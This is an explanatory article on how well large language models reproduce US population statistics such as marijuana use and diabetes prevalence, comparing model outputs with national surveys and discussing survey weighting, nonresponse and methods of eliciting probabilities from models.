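# How accurately large language models reproduce population statistics on health, education and behaviour, tested against US national surveys

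## What it means for a language model to know a population statistic

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. People now ask such programs about populations, such as how common diabetes is at a certain age or how many teenagers have tried a drug. In the United States, federal agencies ask large samples of the public the same questions, so researchers can measure the difference between a model's figure and the survey's. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for many questions, including "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?"

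Whether an unspecified 16-year-old has used marijuana has no single correct answer, because some have and others have not, but the share who have does have a correct value. Plečko and colleagues call knowledge of such shares probabilistic, as opposed to factual knowledge such as the capital of England. A model that gives London a 100% chance of being the capital is better than one that gives it 80%. On the marijuana question, a well-informed model would instead split its probability between "yes" and "no" to match the shares in the population, even though "no" is the likelier answer for any one teenager.

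The real proportions come from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs every year. In 2024, 13.0% of people aged 12 to 17 had used marijuana at least once, compared with 48.8% of those aged 18 to 25 and 51.0% of all adults. Results for 2025 were published in July 2026 (SAMHSA, 2026). The share at exactly 16 is presumably higher than the 13.0% for all 12- to 17-year-olds, because anyone who has tried marijuana still counts as having used it when they are older. Finding that share requires the microdata, the anonymised answers of individual respondents.

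### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

"Knowing the statistics" of marijuana use can mean several things. Here is an invented town of 1,000 people:

| | Has used marijuana | Has never used it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 to 17 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Aged 18 or over | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 465 | 535 | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of marijuana use across the whole town: 46.5% have used it and 53.5% have not. A conditional distribution covers only one group. Among teenagers, 15% have used marijuana and 85% have not, while adults are split evenly. The joint distribution covers age and use together, and consists of the four inner cells as shares of the whole town: 1.5% are teenagers who have used marijuana, 8.5% are teenagers who have not, 45% are adults who have, and 45% are adults who have not.

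The joint distribution determines the marginal and conditional distributions. With X for age group and Y for marijuana use, P(Y | X) = P(X, Y) / P(X), which for the teenagers is 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15. The joint and conditional distributions cannot be calculated from the marginals alone. A model that had learned only the overall rate of marijuana use, 46.5%, would give that figure for teenagers too, about three times the correct one, and the error could not be detected from the overall rate.

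The number of combinations in a joint distribution also grows quickly as variables are added. With ten age bands, two sexes, five racial groups and four levels of education, the town would have 400 kinds of people, many of them with no members at all. People disagree about whether language models can cope with this. Plečko and colleagues contrast the optimism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested in 2024 that humanity had found a universal method for approximating distributions, with a theorem that the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982. Under the theorem, the error in estimating an unknown smooth function of d variables from n observations can in general shrink no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with five. Stone's bound covers the hardest functions of this kind, and real populations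 may be more orderly, so the theorem gives reason for doubt but doesn't settle the dispute.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The program then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

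Even a one-word reply is chosen from a probability distribution. Suppose the marijuana question ends with two options, A for yes and B for no. In the worked example of Plečko and colleagues, the model gives the token A a probability of 0.01 and the token B 0.03, with the rest on tokens that don't answer the question. Rescaling the two gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25% for "yes". A user might never see that 25%, because a program that always picks the more likely option will reply "no" every time. This does no harm on an exam question, where only the top answer counts. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) pointed out in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that the whole split matters for a survey question.

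Training considerably affects how a model splits probability between answers. Developers first train a base model only to continue text. They then train it further on requests and suitable responses, often with human ratings as well, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested both kinds by giving them short descriptions of real people from census records and asking, as a multiple-choice question, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the instruction-tuned models' probabilities were often near 0 or 100%, even when the description left the answer very uncertain. Meta's Llama 3 70B (2024) was on average underconfident by 7 percentage points in its base version and overconfident by 22 points after tuning.

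### Three tasks behind one question

A researcher can test a model on the marijuana question in at least three ways. The first is to ask what percentage of 16-year-olds have ever used the drug and compare the reply with the survey's number. The second is to have the model answer many times as a described person, in this case a 16-year-old. No single reply from such a synthetic respondent can be wrong, so the researcher checks the proportion of each answer against the survey. The third is to give the model a real respondent's age and whatever else the survey recorded, and ask how that person answered. Each prediction can then be checked against the person's actual yes or no.

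These tasks require different answers even from a model with perfect information. Among the invented town's 100 teenagers, the share who have used marijuana is 15%. For someone who knows only their age, the best guess about each teenager is "no", which is right 85 times. But if 100 synthetic respondents all answer "no", the share among them is 0%. If each one instead answers "yes" at random with a 15% probability, the share should come out close to 15%, but only about 75 in 100 answers will match the real individuals (0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745).

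A language model can describe a distribution more accurately in writing than through its next-token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how a coin was biased and asked them to flip it. The next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while written percentages and strings of 30 flips came much closer. The same pattern appeared with surveys of opinions and book preferences. Meister and colleagues measured the gap between model and people as half the sum of the absolute differences over the answer options, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4's written percentages had an average gap of 0.229. Its next-token probabilities had an average gap of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal chance. A test using only next-token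 probabilities would therefore have wrongly suggested that GPT-4 knew nothing about these groups' views.

The mismatch persists in later models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models, the newest of them OLMo-3.1-32B, predict how people in particular countries answer the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest written percentage was not the one with the highest next-token probability. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the answer that most people in a country gave. The written percentages reflected the spread of answers better because they gave some weight to minority answers, while the next-token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

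Whether a base model or its instruction-tuned version is more accurate also depends on the task. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center panel. When stating shares, the tuned version of Olmo 3 32B had an average gap of 0.185 and the base version 0.223. When the models instead gave free-text interview answers as members of a group, the base version did better, at 0.274 against 0.427. Even so, giving every option an equal chance scored slightly better, at 0.271. The base version clearly beat that rule on a second measure, which gives credit for landing near the right answer on an ordered scale. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model of 2026, stated shares most accurately, at 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test it as a respondent. These results concern opinions and may not carry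 over unchanged to drug use or illness.

Predicting outcomes for individuals involves two separate skills: ranking people correctly and giving calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often the events occur. In the income test of Cruz and colleagues, GPT-4o mini ranked people well but was badly calibrated. It gave the higher earner the higher probability of earning over $50,000 in 85% of pairs with one person above that amount and one below, compared with 79% for a simple statistical model the researchers had fitted to 1.5 million census records. Yet its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 24 points on average. When the researchers asked for a numerical probability instead of a letter, the average error fell to 5 points and ranking accuracy fell only slightly, to 83%. A rule that gives every person the population average has the opposite problem, because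 it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two people apart.

Giving a model more personal information has so far done little to improve its predictions about individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its replies with the same person's on 164 new outcomes. Accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.746 when the model had only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 when it had no personal information, and 0.629 for random replies. The full records helped the model tell people apart, but the correlation between its replies and theirs rose only from 0.145 with demographics alone to about 0.20.

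Average error can hide a model's poor performance on people at the extremes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three open models read real Facebook users' posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, the models' answers often stayed close to central values, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other.

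### A baseline risk of diabetes

Plečko and colleagues give an example of a user for whom the difference matters. A 45-year-old woman who has been tired for a long time asks a chatbot for her baseline probability of having diabetes. She does not smoke, and her body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 29.

She needs a conditional share, the proportion of people like her who have diabetes. A model could explain insulin flawlessly and still get this number wrong. The number is the starting point for weighing her symptoms, so an error in it carries through to the final estimate, though a blood test would show whether she has diabetes herself. Suppose, as an invented example, that lasting tiredness is three times as common among people with diabetes as among others. If the correct baseline is 5%, her tiredness raises the probability to about 14%. If the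 chatbot had told her 10%, the same reasoning would give 25%. Plečko and colleagues concluded that the models they tested, the latest of them from 2025, could not supply such baselines reliably.

### Origins of the tests

This line of research took shape in 2023, with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. One of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-003, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, and its answers implied an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, reported more encouraging results. They adapted models to particular news, television or radio content and could then partly predict how the audiences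 answered national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on the census questionnaire instead of opinion polls. In much of this early work a mismatch was hard to interpret, because a model whose answers differ from the public's may not know how the public answers or may simply not be imitating it. Cruz and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity in 2024 by telling the model which population the person came from. In November 2025 Plečko and colleagues tested knowledge of the population directly, with a benchmark that takes its correct answers from ten US datasets, including the drug-use survey.

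## How national surveys supply the correct answers, and how far to trust them

A benchmark's ground truth, the figure it treats as the correct answer, is usually an estimate from a sample. A gap between a model's answer and that figure can come from an error in the model, the survey, or both.

### From a sample to a population figure

National surveys choose people at random, in stages. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) selects small areas in every state, then addresses within them, then up to two residents aged 12 or over at each address. Because every stage is random, statisticians can calculate each person's probability of selection. These probabilities differ because the survey deliberately samples more teenagers and young adults than their share of the population, so that it has enough of them to study. According to SAMHSA's *2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health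 (NSDUH) Methodological Resource Book* (2026), people aged 12 to 25 made up 44% of the 2024 sample.

Survey weights correct the imbalance. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population that the respondent represents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculates the weights for its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) in three steps, described in its guide *Weighting*. It first multiplies the probabilities of selection at each stage and takes the inverse, so someone with a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection starts with a weight of 20,000. It then adjusts the weights to account for people who were selected but did not take part. Finally, it scales the weights so that the totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin match Census Bureau figures.

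The invented town from the previous section, with 100 teenagers and 900 adults, shows the effect. Suppose a researcher interviews 20 people from each group:

| | Interviewed | Have used marijuana | Weight | People represented | Users represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 to 17 | 20 | 3 | 100 / 20 = 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Aged 18 or over | 20 | 10 | 900 / 20 = 45 | 900 | 450 |
| Total | 40 | 13 | | 1,000 | 465 |

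The unweighted share is 13 / 40, or 32.5%. The weighted share is 465 / 1,000, or 46.5%, which is the true figure for the town. The unweighted figure is too low because teenagers are half of the sample but only a tenth of the town.

Real surveys show gaps of this kind too. In the 2015–2016 NHANES, the estimated share of adults with high blood pressure was 32.1% with survey weights and 35.9% without them. Among Hispanic adults, the estimates were 23.1% and 33.4%. The CDC explains that part of the gap among Hispanic adults arose because people aged 60 and over, who are more likely to have high blood pressure, made up a larger share of the Hispanic sample than of the Hispanic population.

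Even a correctly weighted estimate depends on who was sampled. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 8 percentage points for a share of 46.5% among 40 people. In the town survey it is larger, about 10 points, because the estimate depends almost entirely on 20 adults. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the town survey's interval runs from roughly 27% to 66%.

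Clustering usually increases the standard error further. NHANES participants travel to a mobile examination centre, so the survey can recruit in only a limited number of places, and people who live near each other tend to be alike. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of CDC that runs NHANES, issued guidance on this after a surge of low-quality papers that it linked to free data and new AI tools. NCHS (2026) warned that analysts who ignore the clustering overestimate their precision and may report differences between groups that are due only to chance. It added that unweighted results do not generalise to the US population.

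### What each survey measures

Plečko and colleagues took correct answers from seven surveys:

| Survey | Run by | How it collects data | Topics in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, 2021–2023 | CDC | Home interview, then physical examination and laboratory tests | Obesity, diabetes, diet |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), 2023 | CDC | Telephone interview | Exercise, diabetes, blood pressure, asthma and other conditions, by state |
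| NSDUH, 2023 | SAMHSA | Interview in person or online | Alcohol and drug use |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), 2023 | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Repeated household interviews, with data from medical providers | Health spending, use of care, insurance |
| American Community Survey, 2023 | Census Bureau | Online or paper form, with follow-up visits | Income, education, employment |
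| General Social Survey, 2022 | NORC at the University of Chicago | Interview in person or online | Political views, party identification |
| Survey of Consumer Finances, 2022 | Federal Reserve Board | Interview | Assets, debt, home ownership, food spending |

All seven release microdata with weights, so a researcher can calculate the share for any group with enough respondents. The benchmark's other three sources work differently. The Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS) collects the number of degrees that colleges award, by sex. These administrative counts have no sampling error, though a college can misreport them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes tables of survey estimates for the sex and race of workers in each occupation. A researcher who has only the tables cannot calculate estimates for a group they omit, such as nurses over 50.

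The third is the FBI's arrest statistics, which come from police agencies. Plečko and colleagues say their questions on these data are about "crime rates by race and sex", but arrests don't measure who commits crimes. If two groups each have 1,000 users of an illegal drug, and police arrest 20 in one group and 40 in the other, the second group accounts for two thirds of the arrests but only half of the users. Arrest rates can differ because of where police patrol, which offences people report and whom officers choose to arrest. The figures also include people whom a court later clears, and they count someone arrested three times as three arrests. A model could therefore score worse for giving the true racial split of offenders than for repeating the arrest shares, so the comparison is fair only if the question is about arrests.

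### People who do not take part

Most people selected for the two main health surveys now don't respond. For the 2021–2023 NHANES, CDC's *NHANES August 2021 August 2023 Response Rates* gives a response rate of 65.6% for the short questionnaire that identifies eligible household members. The survey then selected 22,660 people, interviewed 11,933 and examined 8,860. The overall response rates, which also account for households that didn't complete the short questionnaire, were 34.5% for the interview and 25.6% for the examination, down from 61.3% and 58.7% in 2015–2016. Participation was especially low among men in their twenties. The survey examined 290 of them, so each represented about 73,000 men on average.

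NSDUH's response rate is lower still. SAMHSA's *Methodological Resource Book* (2025) reports that in 2024 the survey screened 21.9% of eligible addresses and interviewed 51.5% of the people it then selected, for an overall response rate of 11.3%. The overall rate was 12.1% in 2022 and 12.3% in 2023. In 2024 the survey interviewed 13,985 teenagers, short of its target of 16,877. For a teenager to take part online, the teenager and a parent both had to be at home for the same phone call, which SAMHSA thinks probably reduced the response.

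The error from a low response rate depends on how much the people who did not respond differ from those who did. Suppose 11% of those selected respond, and 13% of them have used a drug, compared with 16% of the people who did not respond. The true share is 0.11 × 13% + 0.89 × 16%, or 15.7%, so the survey is 2.7 points too low. If the two groups had used the drug equally often, nonresponse would cause no error. Weighting removes the part of the difference that comes from characteristics such as age, sex and race. It can't correct for teenagers who avoid the survey because of drug use if they use drugs more often than respondents with the same characteristics. A large sample, such as the 70,241 interviews of 2024, reduces the standard error but not this bias.

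The surveys also exclude some people entirely. NSDUH covers civilians aged 12 or over living in households, shelters, college dormitories and similar places. According to SAMHSA, it excludes people in jails or hospitals, active-duty military personnel, homeless people outside shelters, and anyone who cannot complete the interview in English or Spanish. NHANES also covers only civilians outside institutions. Some of the excluded groups probably use drugs more than average, so a model asked about "people in the US" could give the correct figure for the whole population and still differ from the survey.

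### What people report and what an examination finds

Survey figures on drug use show what people say they have done. Some respondents hide illegal or embarrassing behaviour, and how many do so depends partly on whether they answer to an interviewer or on a screen. In 2024, 40% of NSDUH interviews were online, but SAMHSA weights them to about 30% of the sample every year so that a change in the mix of interview methods isn't mistaken for a change in drug use. This weighting doesn't show how much drug use goes unreported.

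Question wording also affects people's answers. Until 2023, NSDUH asked about taking inhalants "for kicks or to get high". The wording changed to "for fun or to get high" in 2024 and to just "to get high" in 2025. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* explains that the 2025 change altered answers so much that they can't be compared with those from earlier years.

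For some health conditions, researchers can check self-reports against measurements. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, so surveys that rely on self-reports underestimate obesity, as CDC's *NHANES August 2021–August 2023 Data Released with Obesity Report* (2024) describes. NHANES staff measure both. They found that 40.3% of adults had obesity in 2021–2023, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. A telephone survey such as BRFSS would probably give a lower figure for the same population.

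Similarly, interviews can count only the diabetes cases that people know about, while blood tests can also find undiagnosed ones. The tired 45-year-old woman in the previous section needs a baseline that includes undiagnosed cases. If a benchmark's ground truth covers only diagnosed diabetes, a model could match it perfectly and still give her a figure that is too low.

Even when a survey measures a condition directly, its prevalence depends on the definition used. The high blood pressure figures above count people who meet a threshold of 140/90 or are currently being treated. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold to 130/80, so more people count as having high blood pressure even though their health has not changed. A question about its prevalence therefore has two defensible answers unless it states the threshold.

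### Small groups and missing categories

Few survey respondents would match the woman in this example. NHANES interviewed 579 women in their forties in 2021–2023, so roughly 58 would have been exactly 45. If the true share with diabetes were 10%, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 58), or about 4 percentage points, before any allowance for clustering or unequal weights. The 95% interval would run from about 2% to 18%, so model estimates of 5% and 15% would both fall inside it. Only a handful of those 58 women, perhaps none, would also be non-smokers with a body mass index of 29. For combinations of several characteristics, Plečko and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to the survey data instead of direct counts.

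Agencies limit what they publish for this reason. SAMHSA withholds estimates it considers too imprecise, based on the size of the share, its relative standard error and the number of respondents. CDC recommends broad age bands, such as 40 to 59, for NHANES estimates by age and race. A researcher with the microdata can still calculate figures that the agencies would not publish and treat them as correct answers. The latest NHANES data are also less precise for some racial groups because the survey stopped oversampling by race and Hispanic origin, according to CDC's *Overview of Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES August 2021–August 2023)*.

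National surveys cannot supply a correct answer for some groups. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, compared depression scores simulated by language models with NHANES and found no defensible benchmark for transgender women, transgender men or multiracial adults. A comparison with NHANES would therefore not show whether a model was badly wrong about these groups. For Asian adults, the data allowed a separate figure only from 2011 onwards. Federal policy may widen these gaps in the data. SAMHSA has attached a notice to its *NSDUH 2024 Data Collection Final Report* (2025) stating that variables such as gender "no longer reflect the current Administration's priorities".

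### When the correct answer changes

Survey figures also go out of date, and a change in method can look like a change in the population. The NHANES depression questions are a clear case. The questionnaire lists symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, and respondents say how often each has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Keough used the eight-symptom version, which has a maximum score of 24, and calculated the weighted mean for adults in three periods:

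| Period | Mean score | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2018 | 2.98 | To an interviewer |
| 2017–March 2020 | 3.14 | To an interviewer |
| August 2021–August 2023 | 3.97 | Alone, on a computer with audio |

The mean rose by 0.16 points between the first two periods, which overlap, and by another 0.83 in the third. Part of the later rise may be real, since it spans the COVID-19 pandemic. But CDC also moved the questions from a face-to-face interview to a computer, and people more readily admit to stigmatised symptoms when no interviewer is listening. Everyone in the latest round answered on the computer, so the scores alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The fall in response rates and the new sample design may have contributed too.

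The official rate of depression shows the same pattern. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) counted a score of 10 or more on the nine-symptom version as depression, and found that the rate among people aged 12 and over rose from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (2024) used a different federal survey, the National Health Interview Survey, and found symptoms of depression in 21.4% of adults in 2022. That figure is higher partly because it includes milder symptoms.

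A model that estimated the mean score at 3.0 would be almost exactly right by the first period's data and nearly a point too low by the latest. The choice of period can therefore change the size of a model's error and sometimes its direction. In Keough's audit, the simulated scores were too high compared with either period's data, but the excess was 0.86 to 1.28 points smaller with the newest data.

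Agencies also revise published figures and change how they run their surveys. With its 2025 results, SAMHSA introduced a new model for estimating how many adults have a mental illness and applied it back to 2021, so its estimates for those years may differ from the ones it first released. It also corrected errors in its nicotine vaping figures for 2022 to 2024, and it advises against combining the 2025 data with data from 2020 or earlier. CDC paused NHANES after August 2023 to update the survey. For 2025–2026, it plans to visit 20 areas a year instead of 15 and to oversample children and people aged 65 or over, which will again complicate comparisons with earlier rounds.

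## How a probability is obtained from a model

A researcher who wants a model's figure for marijuana use at 16 must first choose a procedure for getting it, known as elicitation. The same model can do worse than blind guessing under one procedure and clearly better under another. There are five main procedures, shown here for the marijuana question:

| Method | What the prompt asks for | What the researcher records |
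|---|---|---|
| Question-answer prompting | "Yes" or "no" for a person aged 16 | Next-token probabilities of the two answer letters |
| Likelihood prompting | The probability that a person aged 16 has used it, chosen from 22 options | Midpoint of the option with the highest next-token probability |
| Repeated sampling | "Yes" or "no", in many separate runs | Proportion of runs that end in "yes" |
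| Stated distribution | The percentages of 16-year-olds who have and have not used it | The percentages as written |
| Stated prior | A best estimate of the share, and how uncertain it is | A distribution over possible values of the share |

### Question-answer prompting

Plečko and colleagues word their questions much as a survey interviewer would and label the answers with letters. They then rescale the letters' next-token probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.01 for A ("yes") and 0.03 for B ("no") became 25% for "yes".

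The rescaling hides how much probability the answers originally received. Here they received 4% in total, so the 25% depends on a small part of the model's output. To guard against this, *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tried 32 prompts before each run and flagged the run as uninformative if the valid answers' total probability averaged less than 10%. No run fell below that level. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), who built the *SimBench* benchmark from 20 datasets of human responses, found a total as high as 98% even for a base model with half a billion parameters. A total of 4% is therefore probably unusual.

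A more serious problem is that the order of the answers can change the result. Suppose the researcher swaps them, so that A now means "no", and the model gives A 0.027 and B 0.001. The figure for "yes" drops from 25% to 3.6%. Plečko and colleagues deal with this by averaging over every possible order, which here gives 14.3%. Five answers have 120 possible orders. When there are more than five answers, they average over 120 random orders instead.

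Averaging treats all the letters equally, but it doesn't fully undo the bias. The invented figures above are what a model would produce if, without the bias, it gave "yes" a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9), and the letter A tripled the odds of whichever answer it labelled. The average of 14.3% is too high because the bias adds 15 points in one order and removes only about 6 in the other. A model that always picks A averages exactly 50%, the same as a model that gives both answers equal probability.

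The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict. Many return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so an answer outside that list may get none, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out. Da Silva and colleagues could not get usable next-token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra when it reasoned before answering. The method is also harder to use when answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asked about travel destinations, estimated that scoring 300 three-letter airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

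The marijuana question refers to "a person" without specifying a country or year, but the correct answer comes from a 2023 US survey. A model could therefore lose points for giving a good estimate for 16-year-olds worldwide.

### The census questionnaire study

In an influential early test of this method, the models' answers depended mainly on the order of the answer options. In a study first posted in 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-4 and, in a later version of the study, Llama 3. They compared the models' next-token probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million US residents.

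Normalised entropy, −Σ p log p / log k for k options with probabilities p, measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. Among US residents, it varies widely from question to question. The question about sex splits people almost evenly, while very few people answer "yes" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. But for any one base model, the entropy was similar across questions, which suggested that something other than their content determined the answers.

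The models' preference for particular letters and positions explained much of this result. All the models leaned towards the answer labelled A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex made GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged over different orders of the answer choices. They used every order for questions with six or fewer choices, up to 5,000 orders for questions with more, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. The base models' answers became almost uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but on average they were also closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the US population or of any state. GPT-4's answers came nearest to the census, but were closer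 to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This finding cast doubt on earlier comparisons with opinion polls, because a model whose answers are nearly uniform will appear to match whichever groups are most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to uniform.

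The standard prompt contained no instruction to reflect the US population, so the study does not show that the models lacked census statistics. The averaging also pulls biased answers towards an even split. The result is strong evidence against inferring a population's characteristics from answer letters, but much weaker evidence about what figures a model could produce if asked directly.

### Likelihood prompting

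In likelihood prompting, researchers ask the model for the probability directly. Plečko and colleagues offer the model 22 options, labelled A to V: exactly 0%, twenty ranges of five percentage points, and exactly 100%. They take the option with the highest next-token probability and record the midpoint of its range, so a choice of 10–15% counts as 12.5%. On their benchmark's simpler questions, the best model scored 41 out of 100 this way and 22 with question-answer prompting.

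Because each range is recorded as its midpoint, the figure can be off by up to 2.5 percentage points even when the model picks the right range. This error matters little for marijuana use but a lot for rarer behaviour. If 0.4% of a group had used heroin, the correct range would be 0–5% and the recorded figure would be 2.5%, about six times the true rate. An answer of "0%" would be closer, even though it would imply that nobody in the group had used the drug.

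Taking only the top option also discards information. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to four ranges:

| Range | Probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 0.30 | 12.5% |
| 15–20% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| 20–25% | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| 25–30% | 0.20 | 27.5% |

The method records 12.5%, although the model put 70% of its probability on higher ranges. Weighting each midpoint by its probability would give 19.25%. Letter bias can also affect the choice, because Plečko and colleagues do not shuffle the 22 options. If an outcome such as level of education has several categories, the model's answers may not add up to 100% when a researcher asks about each category separately.

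### Repeated sampling

When a company hides the token probabilities, a researcher can ask the same yes-or-no question many times and calculate the share of yes answers. This share has a standard error, as a survey estimate does, which is largest when the true probability is 50%. With 100 runs, the largest standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points, on either side. If 50 of the 100 answers are yes, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 9,600 runs.

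Plečko and colleagues decided against running each query repeatedly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini because of the cost. They tested these models on 63 tasks with up to 250 queries each, for a total of at most 15,750. Running each query 100 times could have raised that total to almost 1.6 million.

Some studies use much smaller samples. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) included a version with five runs per question, so every share is a multiple of 20%. Da Silva and colleagues kept a demographic group if it had at least 20 valid replies. With 20 replies, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question can reach 22 percentage points either way. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise in the total score, but the figures for single groups remain rough.

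Sampling also depends on a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. If a model gives "yes" 25% and "no" 75%, "yes" comes up in 25% of runs at a temperature of 1, 17% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.2. Two researchers using different temperatures could therefore report very different rates of marijuana use from the same model and prompt.

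More runs reduce only the random error. If the model's underlying split between "yes" and "no" is wrong, a larger sample will estimate the wrong split more precisely. Refusals and unreadable replies can add bias, for instance if a model declines to answer questions about drugs more often for teenagers than for adults.

### Stated distributions

A researcher can instead ask the model to state the whole distribution. Hu and colleagues describe a group, give a survey question and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100. If the program cannot read the reply, they try again up to five times, and if the numbers don't add up to 100, they rescale them. This takes one query instead of hundreds and doesn't require token probabilities. However, for a behaviour found in 0.4% of people, the closest whole-number answers are 0% and 1%.

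Meister and colleagues made the main early comparison, using five models available in 2024. In their coin-flip test, the prompt stated the coin's bias, so the poor next-token probabilities came from how the models expressed the distribution, not from missing knowledge.

The table gives their average gaps for the questions about opinions and book preferences. A gap of 0 is a perfect match, and giving every option an equal chance results in an average gap of 0.363.

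| Model | Written percentages | String of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities | Increase in error from writing to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

Meister and colleagues call the last column the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the difference between describing a group's answers and producing answers like the group's. Some of this gap may come from the short strings. Even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, and written percentages don't have this sampling error. String length can't explain why the gap is so much larger for Opus than for GPT-3.5, since all the models wrote strings of the same length.

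The written percentages were more accurate than the alternatives, but not especially accurate. On the US opinion questions and the book preferences, GPT-4 had an average gap of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people recruited to guess the same distributions. Meister and colleagues did not find GPT-4's smaller gap reassuring, because people are known to misjudge the views of their political opponents.

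### Stated priors

A researcher can ask a model for a Bayesian prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of the share of people who would answer "yes". This shows how confident the model is in its estimate, which a stated distribution of 10% "yes" and 90% "no" does not. The model can give the prior as a best estimate with a range, or as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions. With parameters a and b, the best estimate is a / (a + b), and the prior carries about as much weight as a survey of a + b people.

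Suppose two models are asked what share of 45-year-old women have diabetes. One gives a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, and the other gives one with parameters 20 and 180. Both have a best estimate of 10%, but the first prior is worth about 20 survey respondents and the second about 200. A survey then finds 3 cases among 58 women, or 5.2%. Adding the cases to the first parameter and the women without diabetes to the second moves the first model's estimate to 5/78, or 6.4%, and the second model's to 23/258, or 8.9%. If the true share is close to 5%, the second model's overconfidence makes its updated estimate less accurate, even though both models began with the same figure.

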